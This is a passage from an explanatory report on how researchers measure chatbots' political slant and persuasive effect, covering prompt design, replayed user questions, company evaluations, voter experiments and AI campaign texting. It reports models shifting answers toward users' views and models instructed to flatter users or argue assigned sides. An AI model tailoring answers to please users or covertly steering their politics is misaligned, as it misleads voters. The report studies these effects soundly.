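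Answers to slanted questions also shifted towards the user's view, but mostly when GPT-5.4 mini already leaned that way. Claude-written questions that favoured Ukraine got answers 1.15 points on Ukraine's side, while questions that favoured Russia got nearly neutral ones. The exception was AI adoption, where answers shifted towards both enthusiasts and sceptics. If political questions generally work like this, when two neighbours with opposite views ask leading questions, one will get support and the other will get a nearly balanced answer.

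The two ways of writing prompts sometimes gave very different results. For neutral information requests about climate change, replies leaned 1.63 points towards urgent action with templates and 0.39 points with Claude-written prompts. The templates used the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which may have suggested that a response was needed. Across all 18 combinations of topic and neutral request, the average distance from neutral was 0.48 points with templates and 0.07 points with Claude-written prompts.

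Climate change and Ukraine account for 85% of the difference between the two methods. On the other four topics, the methods differ by only about 0.1 points on average, so a few badly chosen phrases may cause most of the difference. Chalkidis thinks such phrases are hard to avoid, because every phrase has to fit grammatically into every template and still work when the prompt takes a side.

Three people ranked the prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. They ranked Claude's prompts level with real ones and the templates below both, although they often disagreed with each other. But Chalkidis didn't score replies to the real prompts, because most combinations had too few of them. The two methods therefore give different results, but we don't know whether Claude's prompts get the answers real users get. A language model asked to write a neutral question may word it more carefully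 than most people would.

Models were better than people at distinguishing the templates from real messages. This could matter if models answer differently when they detect a test, but Chalkidis didn't check whether they do.

### Replaying what people asked

The most direct approach is to send real questions, unchanged, to a different model. Aldahoul and colleagues, who also ran a persuasion experiment with people, took 42,300 American conversations from WildChat and used a model to find 1,493 political ones. They kept the 1,019 with no more than three turns and sent the first substantive political question from each to five newer models. Three other models then judged whether each reply, including the original from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was conservative, neutral or liberal. All three gave usable judgements for 883 conversations.

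| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |

Most replies were neutral, though every model leaned liberal, as Aldahoul and colleagues emphasize. In their survey tests, every model also came out on the Democratic side, and some were more liberal than the average strong Democrat. Those tests required a one-word answer for or against each policy, so a model couldn't explain both sides, as it often does when someone asks an ordinary question.

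The exact percentages are less reliable. The judges agreed only modestly (0.38 on the same scale as before). They saw all six replies together and also ranked them from most conservative to most liberal, which may have made small differences look political. Anthropic and Mistral each supplied both a judge and one of the five newer models, although the paper describes the judges as coming from laboratories that hadn't made any of those models.

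Using real questions doesn't guarantee a typical sample either. Sixty-six of the questions were about alternate histories involving the Nazis, and the judges labelled 59% of Grok's replies to them as conservative, which accounts for roughly a third of all its conservative replies. A few enthusiasts could have written most of those questions, and the replies don't show how Grok would explain a tax bill.

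The replay also compares old OpenAI models with newer models from other companies, so it can't show whether people who use ChatGPT today get more neutral answers than people who use its rivals.

### The companies' own tests

Chatbot companies could base their tests on far more conversations than outsiders can. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI says its test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics mirrors real use. The topics came from U.S. party platforms and cultural debates, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that the prompts ranged from "conservative charged" through neutral to "liberal charged".

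OpenAI looked for five kinds of bias, including dismissing the user's view, reinforcing it and presenting political opinions as the model's own. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and slightly slanted prompts. OpenAI says GPT-5 showed 30 percent less political bias than previous models (The Decoder, *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models*).

Each topic had one prompt of each kind, so two-fifths of the prompts were charged. In WildChat, users revealed a political position in only 8.2% of political conversations. The test is therefore much harder than ordinary use, which makes sense if the aim is to find out when a model fails.

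The Decoder also reports OpenAI's finding that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses in actual use showed political bias. That figure probably counts responses on every subject. If 1% of them concerned politics, up to 1% of the political responses could have shown bias.

Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite sides. AINews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness* describes 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, research questions and humour. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* says the tasks represent common ways people might ask Claude for help. A model scores well on even-handedness if it puts similar effort into both sides. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports that in 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and Claude Opus 4.1 95%, slightly behind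 Grok 4 at 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%.

Anthropic used Claude to grade the replies, then repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two models disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them, though polite and neutral, didn't do what the user had asked.

Even-handedness is different from neutrality. A chatbot that writes equally rousing speeches for a user who supports the bus lane and one who opposes it treats both fairly, but each may still end up more certain of their own view. Anthropic separately scores whether replies mention opposing views. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the company as saying there is no agreed definition of political bias and "no consensus on how to measure it".

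Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports newer scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also describes a test with 600 election prompts based on how people talk to Claude. Half were legitimate, such as requests for help with campaign material, and half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation. Opus responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 99.8% of the time. People presumably don't make harmful requests half the time, so these scores don't measure success rates in ordinary use.

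Another set of more than 600 prompts contained questions about the midterms, such as who was running. These are close to the practical questions many voters ask. Opus searched the web for 92% of the prompts and Sonnet for 95%, but the answers could still be wrong even when the models looked for current information.

### Counting common requests more

A test that includes equal numbers of essays and questions gives essays more weight than they have in real use. Chalkidis's results for people sceptical of urgent climate action show how much this can matter. The table scores GPT-5.4 mini's replies to the Claude-written prompts, and a positive score means the reply leaned towards the sceptic. The last column uses the shares of information seeking, opinion and writing that Zu found in political messages, rescaled to add up to 100%.

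| Request | Lean towards the sceptic | Equal weights | Weights from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | −0.02 | 33.3% | 74.3% |
| Opinion | −0.14 | 33.3% | 10.8% |
| Writing | 1.00 | 33.3% | 14.9% |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.28** | **0.12** |

The model's replies are the same in both cases, but its average lean falls by more than half. Nearly all of that lean comes from writing requests in which the user asked for a sceptical text.

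The weights are rough because Zu's shares cover every political subject, and climate sceptics may ask for different things. The categories don't quite match either. Chalkidis counts questions such as whether a policy is ethical as requests for an opinion, while Zu may count them as information seeking. The mismatch makes little difference here because the scores for information and opinion are both close to zero.

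It's also debatable whether test questions should be weighted by how often people ask them. Someone who asks a question may be the only person to read the answer, while a speech or an opinion article can reach hundreds of people. Researchers interested in what the public reads might give writing requests more weight than their frequency alone would give them.

### What old conversations can't supply

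Public logs go out of date quickly. Chalkidis searched them for real messages about Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel and found only four. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) avoids this problem by taking 60 issues from American and Chinese news outlets and testing models with 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese. On issues related to China, the language of the prompt affected the slant more than the model's country of origin did, which an English-only test would miss. But people don't necessarily ask chatbots about the topics in the news.

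The answers can go out of date too. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They collected over 16 million responses and found that the models' behaviour changed during the campaign, and also when a prompt included demographic details about the user. They wrote a structured survey instead of sampling real conversations, so the study is better evidence of how stable the answers were than of the answers voters saw.

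Replaying a question also removes its context. The person who first asked it might now use a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, searches the web and follows the company's own instructions, but Chalkidis tested the models without any of these. If chatbots adapt to politics they infer from earlier messages, as the Penn State researchers found, the same question about the bond could get a different answer in ordinary use than it did in the test.

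Replaying a real conversation with a new model becomes difficult after the first question, because the user's next message responds to what the old model said and may not make sense if the new model says something else. This matters less for WildChat conversations, most of which have only one user message, than for long ones like those of Adam Johnson, who spent hours on his ballot. Anthropic's election tests include simulated conversations with several turns, but these imitate people trying to run influence campaigns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of them and Opus 4.7 in 94%.

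Finally, a sample that reflects ordinary use will contain few of the requests that matter most in an election. If one political question in a thousand asked whom to vote for, a model that always named a candidate would look almost the same, on average, as one that never did. The Princeton researchers could measure whether ChatGPT named a candidate because they had people ask it for voting advice directly, instead of relying on requests found in chat logs.

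## Can effects be measured while people use a chatbot as they like?

Researchers testing whether a chatbot's answers change people's minds must decide how much freedom to give participants. More freedom makes the conversations more like ordinary use but also makes any effect harder to detect.

### Free questions on a set topic

Researchers can move a small step away from a persuasion experiment by setting the topic but letting people research it in their own way. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report trials by the UK's AI Security Institute that did this with 2,858 people, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In the first trial, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, picked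 at random, and rated the statements again. Some used an internet search engine, and the others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model.

People came to believe true statements more and false ones less on the topics they had researched, and the effect was about the same whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The estimated effect of doing the research was 0.26, and the difference between the two tools was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes and search users in about 20.

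People also came to agree more with progressive views on the topics they had researched, and less with conservative ones. Looking something up can therefore change opinions even when nobody is trying to persuade. The shift was again about the same size with either tool, so using a chatbot instead of a search engine made little difference in this trial. That comparison may already be out of date, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results.

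In a second trial, 1,711 people used a version of GPT-4o that had no special instructions, was told to support the user's existing beliefs, or was told to argue for a randomly chosen side. The instructions made no detectable difference. This seems to contradict the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, who is also a lead author of this study.

The two results are probably compatible, because the trial's main measure was whether people got better at telling true statements from false ones. A chatbot that argues for a random side will push some people towards the facts and others away from them, and these effects can cancel out. The same can happen with the flattering chatbot, which supports accurate and inaccurate beliefs alike. The trial is good evidence that these instructions didn't leave people less informed on average, but weak evidence that they didn't persuade anyone. The researchers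 also measured extremism by counting people who switched sides, which misses anyone who became firmer in their original position.

### Ordinary chatbots and instructed ones

Aldahoul and colleagues, who replayed WildChat questions to newer models, also ran an experiment that compares default behaviour with directed persuasion. They asked 1,523 Americans to consider four policy proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, software randomly assigned the participant either no conversation or three minutes with a chatbot, and the participant then chose to support or oppose the proposal. Participants didn't tell the chatbot their view beforehand, so this was not a stated-position test.

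The researchers picked models that had leaned conservative or liberal on that topic in their survey tests. In some conversations they told the model to argue for the side it had leaned toward, and in others they told the same model only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Participants didn't know which kind of conversation they were having.

People's answers matched the chatbot's side 10.6 percentage points more often when it had instructions to argue than when it didn't. The researchers also divided the odds of a conservative answer after talking to a conservative-leaning model by the odds after talking to a liberal-leaning one. This ratio was 3.36 times as high with instructions as without them. Without instructions, it was 0.98, where 1 means the model's lean made no difference, and the estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points. Neither people who talked to conservative-leaning models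 nor those who talked to liberal-leaning ones answered differently from people who had a balanced conversation or none.

This is the most direct evidence so far that the large effects in persuasion experiments come from the instructions rather than the chatbot itself. The researchers planned to recruit up to 2,000 people but stopped early, under a rule set in advance, because more data were very unlikely to show an effect of the chatbot's default behaviour.

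The researchers say the result excludes the smallest effect they would have considered meaningful. That threshold was about 4 percentage points, judging by how the paper's other odds ratios convert. This is larger than the effect of the campaign advertisements they use for comparison, which moved votes by 0.7 to 2.3 points. The top of the plausible range is lower than the threshold, at about 1.4 points, so an ordinary chatbot could still change the answer of one person in a hundred without this study detecting it.

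It's also unclear how much the default conversations differed. The models' leans came from the one-word survey tests, and most replies to the WildChat questions had been neutral. The conservative-leaning models for gun control included Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which leaned Democratic in the survey tests overall. People may have resisted slanted answers, or the answers may have had little slant. Either would mean that these models had little influence in a short chat, but the difference would matter if a company later made its chatbot more slanted, because only the first explanation suggests that users would be unaffected.

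In 391 cases, participants typed nothing during the three minutes. Leaving those cases out barely changed the results, but they show that an experiment can give a chatbot to people who have nothing to ask it.

### Voters with real ballots

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher studied people who had to decide how to vote on ballot measures. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each of them one of three measures on the November ballot. One would raise the minimum wage, one would allow more rent control, and one would increase penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half the participants got BallotBot, a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini that drew its answers from the state's official voter guide. The other half got a digital copy of the guide.

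In a paid quiz, BallotBot users answered 89% of the harder questions correctly, compared with 76% for guide users. This was only partly free use, since about 35% of the messages to BallotBot were pasted quiz questions. But participants had also written down up to three questions of their own whose answers would help them decide how to vote, and they could later look for the answers without being paid. BallotBot users spent about 44 seconds on this and guide users about 25, though both groups were equally likely to say they had found an answer. The researchers treat the extra time as engagement, but some of it may just be typing and waiting for replies.

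At the end of the survey, 12% of BallotBot users opened a link to information about another measure, compared with 7% of guide users. Both groups could keep using their tool at home, but only about one in seven did so in the following week, even though the researchers sent everyone a reminder with a link. Republicans made up 4% of the people who went back to BallotBot and 18% of those who didn't. The returning users scored 9 percentage points higher on a second quiz, but people who chose to return may have been better informed anyway. Across everyone who took that quiz, the BallotBot and guide groups scored the same.

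The study found no clear effect on votes, but its sample was too small to be informative. By the post-election survey, 38% of participants had dropped out, leaving between 218 and 262 voters for each measure.

| Measure | Effect of BallotBot on voting yes | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | +1.0 points | −10 to +12 |
| Rent control | +8.6 points | −5 to +22 |
| Criminal penalties | +9.0 points | −3 to +21 |

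These figures don't establish the paper's conclusion that the chatbot did not change voting decisions. The minimum-wage measure failed by less than 3 points, so the study could easily have missed an effect large enough to change the outcome of the vote. The study also compared two ways of reading the same official guide, so it can't show how a voter who asks a chatbot differs from one who reads nothing.

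Other election studies have found broadly similar results. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, describes three experiments by the political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues with nearly 2,900 American voters under 35 who didn't identify with a party. A chatbot discussed the issues each person cared about and explained where the parties stood. People's knowledge of the parties' positions on those issues improved by about 13 percentage points, but the chatbot had little effect on which party they preferred or how they planned to vote.

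Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* studied 2,474 voters in California and Texas in 2024. Some were given an AI voter guide and the rest could use any source they preferred, which is a more realistic comparison than an assigned document. People with the AI guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and they chose candidates closer to their own policy views. As with Adam Johnson's ballot, people's votes could change without their positions on any issue changing.

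The Stanford team plans to test a newer assistant, VoteMate, which works alongside a voter's actual ballot. *CivicChats* describes another preregistered study that compares three versions of a chatbot for voters with sources that aren't chatbots. These tools are built for elections, so even a clear result might not apply to the general-purpose chatbots most people use.

Election studies can recruit more people when the researchers control the content. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) enrolled 5,432 registered voters in the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign, and 4,385 came back after the election. Chatbots and articles that refuted rumours in advance reduced belief in them about equally. But the participants hadn't sought out the refutations, so the larger sample doesn't bring the study closer to ordinary use.

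### Letting some people choose

In all of these studies, researchers decided who would use the chatbot. *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection* (Gaines and Kuklinski, 2011) proposed an experiment that lets some participants choose for themselves. A chatbot version would randomly divide people into three groups. One group would have to use the chatbot, another would have to do something else, and the third would choose between the two.

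The choice group contains people who pick the chatbot (choosers) and people who don't. Random assignment means that the other groups contain about the same share of each, even though nobody can identify them individually. In the choice group, the non-choosers do the same thing as everyone in the control group, so any difference between those two groups must come from the choosers:

effect on choosers = (choice group's average − control group's average) ÷ share who choose the chatbot

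Similar reasoning gives the effect on everyone else:

effect on non-choosers = (chatbot group's average − choice group's average) ÷ share who don't choose it

Suppose again that a chatbot moves people 8 points on average and that one person in five would choose to use it. The table shows how to tell from the choice group's results whether those people are easier or harder to persuade than the rest.

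| | Choosers are easier to persuade | Choosers are harder to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's average | 50 | 50 |
| Chatbot group's average | 58 | 58 |
| Choice group's average | 53.2 | 50.4 |
| Effect on choosers | 3.2 ÷ 0.2 = 16 | 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 |
| Effect on non-choosers | 4.8 ÷ 0.8 = 6 | 7.6 ÷ 0.8 = 9.5 |

However, dividing by a small share magnifies chance errors. A software guide, *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, includes data from the original study, which was about attack ads. Democrats who had to see the ads rated Barack Obama at 80.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who couldn't see them rated him at 76.7. Those given a choice, 41% of whom chose the ads, averaged 80.3. The formula gives an effect of about 9 points on those who chose the ads, but with only 233 Democrats in the study, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −10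 to 27.

Comparing people who chose the ads with people who didn't mixes the effect of the ads with whatever made some people want to see them. That comparison alone would have suggested that the ads lowered Obama's rating by 4 points.

The method assumes that a treatment works the same way whether or not people choose it. This is more doubtful for a chatbot than for an advertisement, because the content of a conversation depends on the user. A voter who wants to know about a reservoir bond has his own question to ask, and he might type something quite different if a survey told him to discuss the bond. The formula for choosers doesn't use the group that had to talk to the chatbot, so it measures the effect of conversations people wanted. The formula for non-choosers is less trustworthy because it does use that group.

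Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2014), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, extended the method to more than two options. This would be useful for studying chatbots, since people might otherwise use a search engine, a newspaper or nothing. They first ask everyone what they would prefer, then randomly assign each person either to a set option or to a free choice. People don't always choose what they said they would, so the method checks stated preferences against the choices of the free-choice group, and gives a range of possible effects instead of a single number. They tested it on 3,023 Americans, using clips from political and entertainment television.

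Another difficulty is that who chooses to use a chatbot depends on the alternatives. Many people will pick a chatbot over a blank screen, but fewer will pick it over a cooking show. Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, gets around this by asking people the smallest payment they would accept to take part. The computer then draws a payment at random. Anyone who asked for less takes part and receives the amount drawn, and anyone who asked for more is left out. People do best by answering honestly, because if they ask for too much they may miss a payment they would have accepted, and if they ask for too little they may have to take part for less than they wanted.

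Srinivasan tested the method with 823 people and two advertisements about gun control. The advertisement in favour of gun control had little effect overall, but it raised the issue's priority among the people most willing to watch. The advertisement against it reduced support for gun control among both willing and reluctant viewers. He calculates that comparing two groups with this method requires about a third as many people as Knox and colleagues' design. The method can't cover people who refuse every payment offered, but those people are unlikely to start a political conversation with a chatbot at home.

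### Encouraging people at random

The designs described so far take place inside a survey, with a chatbot the researchers supply. In an encouragement design, participants can use their own chatbot at home. Researchers encourage a randomly chosen half to use it, for example with a free subscription or a message suggesting that they ask about the measures on their ballot. Those encouraged can ignore the suggestion, and people in the other group can use a chatbot too. Some weeks later, the researchers survey both groups.

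Researchers then compare everyone who got the encouragement with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used a chatbot. Comparing only the users would bring back the problem that people who choose to ask a chatbot may differ from those who don't. If encouragement affects opinion only by increasing use, the difference in opinion divided by the increase in use is the average effect on people who used the chatbot because of the encouragement.

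*Directional AI Advice* (2026) used this kind of calculation in healthcare. Researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot for their appointment, and the offer raised use by 17 percentage points. Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to accept. Patients who weren't offered the chatbot couldn't use it. A political study wouldn't have such a clean comparison, because people who weren't offered a chatbot could still open ChatGPT.

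Studies that encourage some people to use a chatbot for politics need many participants. Suppose encouragement raises political use by 20 percentage points, and that use shifts opinions by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Only a fifth of the encouraged group has changed its behaviour, so the two groups' averages will differ by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. Opinions vary far more than that from person to person, and a typical standard deviation might be 25 points.

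Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power) and accept a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist. The standard formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With a standard deviation of 25 and a difference of 0.4, the study needs about 61,300 people in each group. That is nearly 123,000 in total, well above the 76,977 in the UK persuasion experiments, which were unusually large.

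Asking for people's opinions beforehand reduces the number of people a study needs, because much of the variation between them was there from the start. If the earlier answers correlate with the later ones at 0.9, they account for 81% of the variation (0.9²), so the study needs only 19% as many people, or about 11,650 per group.

| Increase in use | Difference between groups | People per group | With earlier answers |
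|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 2.0 points | 2,450 | 470 |
| 50 percentage points | 1.0 points | 9,800 | 1,860 |
| 20 percentage points | 0.4 points | 61,300 | 11,650 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.2 points | 245,000 | 46,600 |

The top row describes an experiment in which everyone in one group talks to the chatbot and nobody in the other does. It needs one twenty-fifth as many people as the design with a 20-point increase, which largely explains why researchers prefer laboratory conversations. Luettgau and colleagues say that field data linking chatbot use to later attitudes and behaviour are extremely sparse.

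Even 11,650 may be too few. That number assumes a correlation of 0.9, which is high, particularly for a subject people have barely thought about, such as a local bond. At 0.7, the number rises to about 31,300. If a fifth of participants drop out, as happened within a week in the BallotBot study, researchers have to recruit a quarter more people than they need at the end. The 2-point effect is also a guess. If ordinary use moves opinion by only 1 point, every number in the table quadruples.

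Encouragement can also affect opinions directly. A message telling people to ask a chatbot about immigration may remind them that immigration is an issue and lead them to turn to the news instead. Researchers could reduce this problem by urging the comparison group to read about immigration, without mentioning chatbots. The result would still apply only to people who respond to encouragement, and not to the heaviest users, who would have asked a chatbot anyway.

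A chatbot company could easily find enough people by showing a suggestion to a random selection of its users. It would still have to survey them, and few companies are likely to want the publicity of running an experiment on voters' political views during an election.

### Following people's own conversations

The least intrusive option is to observe people without changing how they use the chatbot. Participants download their chat histories, donate them to researchers, and answer surveys at regular intervals. Researchers need both sources. If the voter in the reservoir bond example had taken part, the surveys might show that he was undecided in September and opposed in October, and the log would show what he asked in between and what the chatbot told him.

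Researchers could have a model infer people's opinions from their messages instead of using surveys, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates of people's psychology are at best weak approximations that may not carry over to other settings. Political opinions are especially hard to infer because most people who ask political questions don't reveal a position.

Linked records still can't establish cause without some random variation. A newspaper investigation into the bond's costs could both turn the voter against it and prompt him to ask the chatbot about it, so his opinion would change around the time of the conversation even if the chatbot had no influence. Combining donated logs with random encouragement would help, because the encouragement supplies the random variation and the logs show who responded and what they asked. The logs would be more accurate than asking people to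 remember how often they used a chatbot, but the study would need just as many participants.

Privacy is a serious obstacle. A chat history can include medical worries, work documents and complaints about relatives who never agreed to take part. Software on the participant's own computer could pick out the political conversations and send only those, but it would miss some, and it would leave out earlier messages that may have shaped the answers. Letting participants delete whatever they like is fairer to them, but the data may then be selective, because someone embarrassed by a question about a conspiracy theory can remove it.

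The people who agree to donate may also be unusual, and dropouts can distort the results further. If people who distrust chatbots stop answering the surveys, average trust will appear to rise even if nobody's views have changed. Mitchell and colleagues describe studies that combined chat logs with questionnaires over three to twelve weeks, but their examples mostly concern loneliness, companionship and personal relationships. Those subjects are easier to study than politics because researchers can recruit people who will talk about them often.

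Political conversations are much rarer. Suppose 1,000 people donate their histories and each has 50 conversations a month. If 0.5% of those conversations are mainly about politics, as in Anthropic's spring data, researchers would have 250 political conversations to study each month. Those would span every issue and candidate, so perhaps only a few would concern any one ballot measure.

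## What can a laboratory effect tell us about the population?

Studies of ordinary use need so many people that most evidence on chatbots and opinion will probably keep coming from experiments with set tasks. Those experiments are good for measuring how far a chatbot could shift people's opinions if a campaign, a government or the company that runs it set it up to do so. Usage logs can't be used for this because they only record what people have already done. A company could rewrite the system prompt of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users in an afternoon, and a study of last year's conversations would not predict the effect. It therefore makes sense to measure this capability even if few people use it yet.

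In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human persuaders compete to persuade 6,923 people in text chats. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another of the paper's experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

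*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a persuasive chat raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. A test that measures only opinion could therefore miss a chatbot that is unusually good at getting people to act.

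AI companies have not always tested persuasion well. In 2024 OpenAI rated persuasion a "medium" risk for its o1 model, mainly because raters thought the model's messages were persuasive. But people are poor judges of which messages change minds. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, leaving it to other rules such as its limits on political campaigning. Outside experiments matter more when a company's safety framework doesn't cover persuasion.

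### Campaigns that text voters

During the 2026 midterms, some American campaigns used chatbots in much the way the experiments do. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns whose chatbots text with voters, record what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. As in a directed-persuasion test, someone other than the user sets the goal, but the voter, unlike a crowd-worker, hasn't agreed to talk.

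Most voters don't reply when a political chatbot texts them. Before Wisconsin's supreme court election in April, a group called Defend Our Courts supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, by texting voters it had identified as undecided. The table gives the group's results, from Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), alongside figures from NPR and the trade site CMOtech.

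| Who sent the texts | Reach | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | Over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 replied (about 0.9%) |
| Vector Political, a texting company | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (about 1%) |
| A Washington-focused campaign | Nearly 71,000 texts | 2% replied; 115 donations |

A partner at Vector Political told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond. If every text went to a different person, that would mean at least 125,000 replies, so either many people got several texts or most replies, which can include a one-word "stop", didn't turn into conversations.

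All of these figures come from organizations that sell or use the technology, and none measures a change of opinion. Taylor won by a wide margin, so the result can't show whether the texts helped. For comparison, Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* reports that ordinary text messages raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points.

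Defend Our Courts would have struggled to measure an effect even if it had tried. Suppose it had texted a random half of its 1.1 million voters and somehow learned how all of them voted. The sample-size formula in the previous section gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 percentage points. If the texts affected only the 0.9% who replied, support for Taylor among those people would have had to rise by nearly 30 points to produce that difference.

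Texting also changes what the chatbot can do. In the contest with debaters, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, tells its bots to write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. In that format a chatbot may persuade about as well as a very good volunteer, and its main advantage is that it can talk to thousands of people at once.

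### What it costs to find a listener

A message can change a voter's mind only if she receives it and accepts it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because they have participants talk to the chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured acceptance in two experiments and then bought advertisements to find out how much it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot.

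In the first experiment, about 5,200 people watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, or talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those points remained five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI. In the second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. That result is probably out of date, because newer models beat such videos in the 2026 benchmark described earlier.

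To compare costs, the team used this calculation:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ lasting effect on each person reached

Advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. With computing costs, that came to $3.68 per conversation. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, persuading one voter would cost $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. Offering people $1 to talk lowered the estimate to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48. The team's estimate for YouTube advertising was $100. The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the paper's range for chatbots as $48 to $75.

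A "persuaded voter" here means one more person who supports a policy five weeks later. The effects in the American election experiment were small, so changing a vote for president would presumably cost much more.

The comparison with YouTube depends mostly on how much of each effect is assumed to remain outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain if people saw it as a YouTube advertisement they couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, and the range was 1% to 60%. The team used 1% for the advertisement but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. The table shows the costs under other assumptions.

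| Survey effect that survives in real use | YouTube advertisement | Chatbot, unpaid Meta users |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement 1%, chatbot 100% (the paper's choice) | $100 | $74 |
| Advertisement 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $526 |

The advertisement costs about a tenth as much as the chatbot at the experts' middle estimate, even if the chatbot keeps its full effect. The team deliberately favoured the chatbot. That is reasonable for checking whether chatbots pose a much greater threat than advertising, but it means the paper is not evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

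The true loss for chatbots probably lies between the two extremes. Someone who types a reply is paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But the team counted an exchange as a conversation if the user wrote even one message, while the typical participant in its experiments wrote four. The transcripts also suggested that people on Prolific were easier to persuade, or more willing to engage, than people on Meta.

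Scale is a harder obstacle to overcome. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, a rate similar to the reply rate in Wisconsin. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and, at the 1% assumption, persuade 21,000. The two methods would then persuade nearly the same share of the people who saw an advertisement, but at 14%, the YouTube campaign would persuade 294,000.

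### Telling people what the chatbot is for

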